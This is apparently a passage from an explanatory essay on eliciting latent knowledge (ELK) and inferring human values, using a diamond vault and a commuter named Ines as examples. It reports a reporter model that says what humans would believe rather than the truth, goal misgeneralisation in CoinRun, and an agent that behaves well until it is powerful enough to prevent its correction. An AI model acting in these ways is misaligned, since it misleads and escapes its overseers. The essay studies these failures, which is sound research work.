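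Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculations. The predictor computes the theft before the final video, so the direct translator should be able to answer sooner. But suppose a thief first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter penalised for waiting could stop there and answer "yes". Christiano and colleagues found a possible counterexample to each repair they tried, although some are far-fetched. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a solution that works for every possible predictor.

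### From diamonds to wants

Now replace the vault with a network that predicts people very well, and suppose that it does represent their values somewhere. The question becomes "Which road does Ines want to take?" A direct translator would find whatever represents her wants and put it into words. A human simulator would predict what she would say. Training could also produce a reporter that simply predicts which road she will choose. Here is how the three would answer some questions:

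| Question | Translator of her wants | Predictor of her words | Predictor of her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she rather crash or arrive safely? | Arrive safely | Arrive safely | Arrive safely |
| Does she want the larger or the smaller of two payments that she has to calculate? | The larger | The larger | Sometimes the smaller |
| Which road does she want, if only habit keeps her on the motorway? | The back road | Probably the motorway | The motorway |

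People training a reporter about the diamond can get the correct answer by looking in the vault, but nobody can look at what Ines wants. We can be sure of the answer to the question about crashing, but it does not distinguish between the three reporters. The payments do rule out the predictor of choices, and an experimenter could produce thousands of such cases, since nearly everyone wants more money. To rule out the predictor of words, we would need cases in which a person is sincerely wrong about what she wants and the labeller knows better. The labeller could get those answers only from a theory of human mistakes, so the training data would depend on that theory's normative assumptions.

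People asked to label their own wants also make systematic mistakes. For instance, they may overstate the wants that impress others. If a system can learn the pattern of these mistakes, the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies, and the most capable system will predict what people say they want.

A deeper difference is that Ines's wants might depend on what she would say about them, whereas the diamond's location doesn't depend on what anyone would say. If she has never thought about her route, being asked may lead her to form a preference, like the customer who had no number of baked beans in mind until the waiter asked. A human simulator that correctly predicted her answer would then also be right about what she wants, because she would form the preference in answering. Some people think that a person's values are whatever she would conclude she values after much more thought.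 On that view, a good enough simulation of a more thoughtful Ines gives the right answer by definition. If her values are instead states of her brain, the simulation only provides a guess about them, which could be wrong.

A designer therefore has to decide what values are before calling one reporter honest and the other a failure. The designer also has to choose the circumstances in which to simulate Ines, since she might answer differently in a hurry, after a calm evening, or after a month of driving both roads.

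### A plan to turn the answers into a goal

One plan would use ELK to give an AI system human values. It starts from the observation that a system trained to learn values may end up with two copies of them. The designer builds one copy as a reward function, with great difficulty. The system forms the other as part of its model of the world, because it has to predict people. The plan is to skip the first copy and extract the second:

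1. Train a good predictor and elicit its knowledge of what humans want.
2. Turn that knowledge into a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes.
3. Train an agent to maximise the score.

The plan's author did not expect it to work. Human values are complicated and have no clear boundaries, so getting a model to report all of them is far more ambitious than getting it to report whether somebody has tampered with a camera. The model may also contain no values to extract. People may act on short-lived rules of thumb and give inconsistent answers about which outcomes are good, or their values may depend on details of the brain that a model doesn't need to learn to predict behaviour.

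A separate objection to the third step was that an agent may not pursue the score it was trained on. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned ten points for getting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. An agent trained on a perfect statement of human values could go wrong in the same way. The plan's author accepted this and suggested continuing to train the agent while it was in use, to correct its mistakes. The critic replied that an agent with the wrong goal might behave well until it was powerful enough to prevent correction. This objection applies to any trained agent, wherever its utility function came from.

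### Narrow questions and trusted successors

Christiano and colleagues aim at *narrow elicitation*, which covers only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened. They do not propose asking a predictor what people want. If the predicted video shows happy people, they want to know whether those are the original people living their normal lives, actors, or a moving picture in front of the camera.

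The questions are about why things look normal. Suppose somebody asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". If a tiny machine has replaced part of his brain and produced the answer, "he learned it at school" is clearly the wrong explanation. If he instead names a random number and the machine has influenced his choice, Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as an explanation, because people had no better one in the first place.

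A narrow question might even help with Ines, since "Did she compare the two roads before she turned onto the motorway?" is about what happened. But the predictor might not represent the answer, and we still wouldn't know from a "no" answer whether she likes the routine.

To get from narrow answers to a goal, Christiano and colleagues turn to *indirect normativity*. The designer specifies a procedure for working out what is good and leaves the result open. Applied to Ines, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

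1. An AI system considers the actions it could take today. Each leads to a possible version of Ines tomorrow, and she uses narrow questions to find out whether that version has eaten, is unhurt and has had time to think.
2. She picks the version she would most trust to make decisions for her. She may also pick somebody else.
3. The system predicts whom that person would pick from the same range of possibilities, then whom the next person would pick, and so on.
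4. It takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

With H₀ for Ines today and n for the number of steps:

H₀ → H₁ → H₂ → … → Hₙ

score of an action = how much Hₙ likes it

Ines only has to judge what happens to her over one day. People later in the chain have had longer to learn, so they can judge consequences that she couldn't. Christiano and colleagues think the system mostly has to keep people safe, gather resources and keep options open until people have worked out what they want, so it doesn't need to predict in detail what those later people will think.

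Nobody has to say which parts of Ines's behaviour are biases. If she would rather trust a version of herself who has driven both roads for a month, that version's opinion counts, and the motorway habit may disappear without anyone calling it a mistake. Choosing which version to trust also takes less foresight than approving a plan, because she can tell that somebody is rested and well informed without knowing what that person will decide.

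But her choice of successor can be biased, just like her approval of a plan. A year ahead, she would trust a successor who must wait for the $60, but on day 364 she would trust one who is free to take the $50. Where the chain ends could therefore depend on the day it starts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the people in the chain are "basically reasonable". This is a normative assumption, but it is much shorter than a list of human biases.

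Small risks could also add up. If each choice of successor had a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, and nobody later in the chain could repair the damage, a chain of 100 choices would have only a 37 per cent chance of going well. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because what they do each day affects who they will be tomorrow. That is a good answer to the objection that the procedure adds a new danger, but it does not show that the chain ends with someone whose judgement Ines should accept.

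A person in the chain might also have been manipulated. Suppose a brilliant advertisement makes Ines want to fill the world with paperclips, and no narrow question would reveal the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements. She had no reason to prefer one advertisement to another, and nearly all these versions think the paperclip plan is bad, so the system should discount the one who likes it.

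They recognise that an unusual opinion can be right. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, the average opinion would be mad, so they would give extra weight to conditions that people are adapted to. Ines's commute raises a similar difficulty. Suppose 95 of her 100 possible future selves never try the back road, and the other five try it and prefer it. The average favours the motorway, although only those five have compared the roads. The procedure gives the better answer if she already trusts people who have tried both.

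### When the model's concepts are not ours

An honest reporter has to translate between the predictor's concepts and ours. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding out how the two sets of concepts correspond. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why this matters for values even when a person makes no mistakes in reasoning. People care about trees, friends and other people's happiness, none of which they observe directly. They infer them from what they see and hear, so these things are latent variables in their model of the world. A perfectly rational person chooses the action that maximises

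E[u(latent variables) | action]

where u is her utility function and E is an average over the possibilities in her own model.

She also wants the things she cares about to be real. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some worlds there is a genocide in a distant country, but most people don't notice it in the pictures. When a news photograph of a mass grave appears, they rank that world low. The system may infer that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

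It seems the system should pursue what people care about, not their estimates of it, but this is difficult when someone cares about something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. The system will make poor predictions if it uses that person's model of the world, but its own model contains no ghosts whose happiness it could increase.

One suggested remedy is to translate each state of the system's world into states of the person's world, with a probability for each:

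value of a state = sum of (probability that it counts as h × value the person gives h)

Suppose Ines gives ten points to a safe road and none to an unsafe one. The system has only measurements of bends, surfaces and speeds, not the concept of a safe road. If a road with certain measurements has a 90 per cent chance of counting as safe by her standards, its expected value is nine points. This works as long as her concept refers to something in the world, unlike the concept of a ghost.

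Christiano and colleagues consider the pointers problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification. Wentworth thinks the hard part is connecting a person's concepts to the world, and that values add little conceptual difficulty. Christiano had earlier taken nearly the opposite view, in the discussion where he suspected goal inference was ill-posed. Another researcher had proposed inferring a person's concepts and wants together, then translating the wants into the AI system's concepts. Christiano answered that ontology identification could explain how a person's behaviour would change if her picture of the world changed, but he did not see how it would help with the rest of goal inference. He expected anyone who solved goal inference to deal with ontology along the way.

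The other researcher largely agreed, but still thought easy versions of ontology identification were worth solving. Solving them could help a system carry out concrete physical tasks, and no direct approach to goal inference seemed promising.

Ines's commute supports Christiano. If she took the motorway because she believed the back road was still under repair, a good translator could reveal that belief, and we would expect her to switch once she learned the truth. But in the habit account she has no false belief, and the system could not determine whether she likes the motorway even if it shared all her concepts. This difficulty does not arise in Wentworth's example because the person in it always maximises her expected utility.

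Ontology identification may itself depend on values. Two researchers have argued that a system cannot learn from factual questions alone how to extend human concepts to very unfamiliar cases. They imagine a method that learns from a limited set of such questions and is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and always to get at least one case right that people could not have labelled. We could add the new cases to the training set and run the method again. If we kept finding suitable predictors, we could repeat this until the method covered every case.

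Some of those cases would be very strange. Suppose a machine turns a diamond into its exact mirror image. Nobody would care about the difference. If the machine does the same to a dog, the dog looks healthy but starves, because its molecules are reversed and it can't live on any food on Earth. Whether to call such a dog "healthy" depends on what we care about in a dog, which the training questions didn't cover. The two researchers conclude that no method can have both guarantees. They say a method that stopped before it reached the dog would not escape the argument, because knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people care about.

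They acknowledge that they have not proved this. Critics answer that the guarantees were meant only for questions with definite answers, and that a reporter could call the rest "unclear". This seems a good reply for the diamond, since the vault's owner can reject any plan with an unclear result. It helps less with what people want, because "unclear" may be the honest answer about Ines's road, but her navigation app still has to suggest a road.

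### Experiments on eliciting what models know

Recent experiments have tested whether researchers can bring out what a language model knows when people cannot supply reliable answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model no correct answers at all. Their program searched for a set of labels that fit together, using the score

α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

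where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The second part is necessary because labels that are all "true" are easy to predict. They also contradict each other, since two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right.

Training on the labels the method found worked as well as training on correct answers for judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. This training worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. But the correct answer in that last task was whatever the majority of four people had said, so a simulator of majority opinion would also have scored well.

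Another task gives better evidence that the method can go beyond human judgement. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. People were right about 60 per cent of the time, while the method reached 80 per cent, as good as training on the correct answers. If the method had merely copied human guesses, its accuracy should have stayed near 60 per cent.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method was bound to fail. They imagined somebody who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this taste. The model did no better than chance. It had learned a common idea of helpfulness from human writing, but it could not know a private taste like this one, or like Ines's liking for straight roads, if she has one.

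Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods under less favourable conditions. Some methods used no correct answers, and others learned from easy questions and were tested on harder ones. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, because that pattern was more prominent in the model. A method meant to find what people want could similarly find what they say they want.

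They also mixed mathematical solutions with claims about what politics *ought* to be like, and they thought a good method should report low confidence in the political claims. No method reliably handled any of the challenges. Combining several predictors, which Christiano and colleagues had also recommended as a precaution, helped only in part.

Some of these methods look for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates a claim from its denial. The search uses no correct answers, so it cannot determine which end of that direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that agreed better with the known answers. The same ambiguity arises with wants, because a person behaves identically to a reversed twin who has the opposite wants and acts against them.

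Other researchers have tried to design training in which simulating a human judge fails. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes using labels from a second model to train an honest persona in a language model. The second model has been told which responses came from biased instructions. A reviewer who saw only the responses would not know this, so a persona that imitated the reviewer would get some labels wrong.

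Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar idea for the vault, in which the person who tampers with the camera also labels the recording. They objected that a reporter could learn to simulate a better-informed human and still miss tampering that no human understands. Applying the idea to wants would require a labeller with inside information about what somebody really wants. A researcher could have that information about a simulated commuter whose reward function they wrote, but not about Ines.

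*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements of varying quality, along with information about how good each one is. The hope is that the model can then answer as an ideal evaluator would, although no such evaluator took part in the training. To apply this to Ines's choice between $50 and $60, the designer would first have to rank her calm answers against her tempted ones, and that ranking would probably decide what the ideal Ines chooses.
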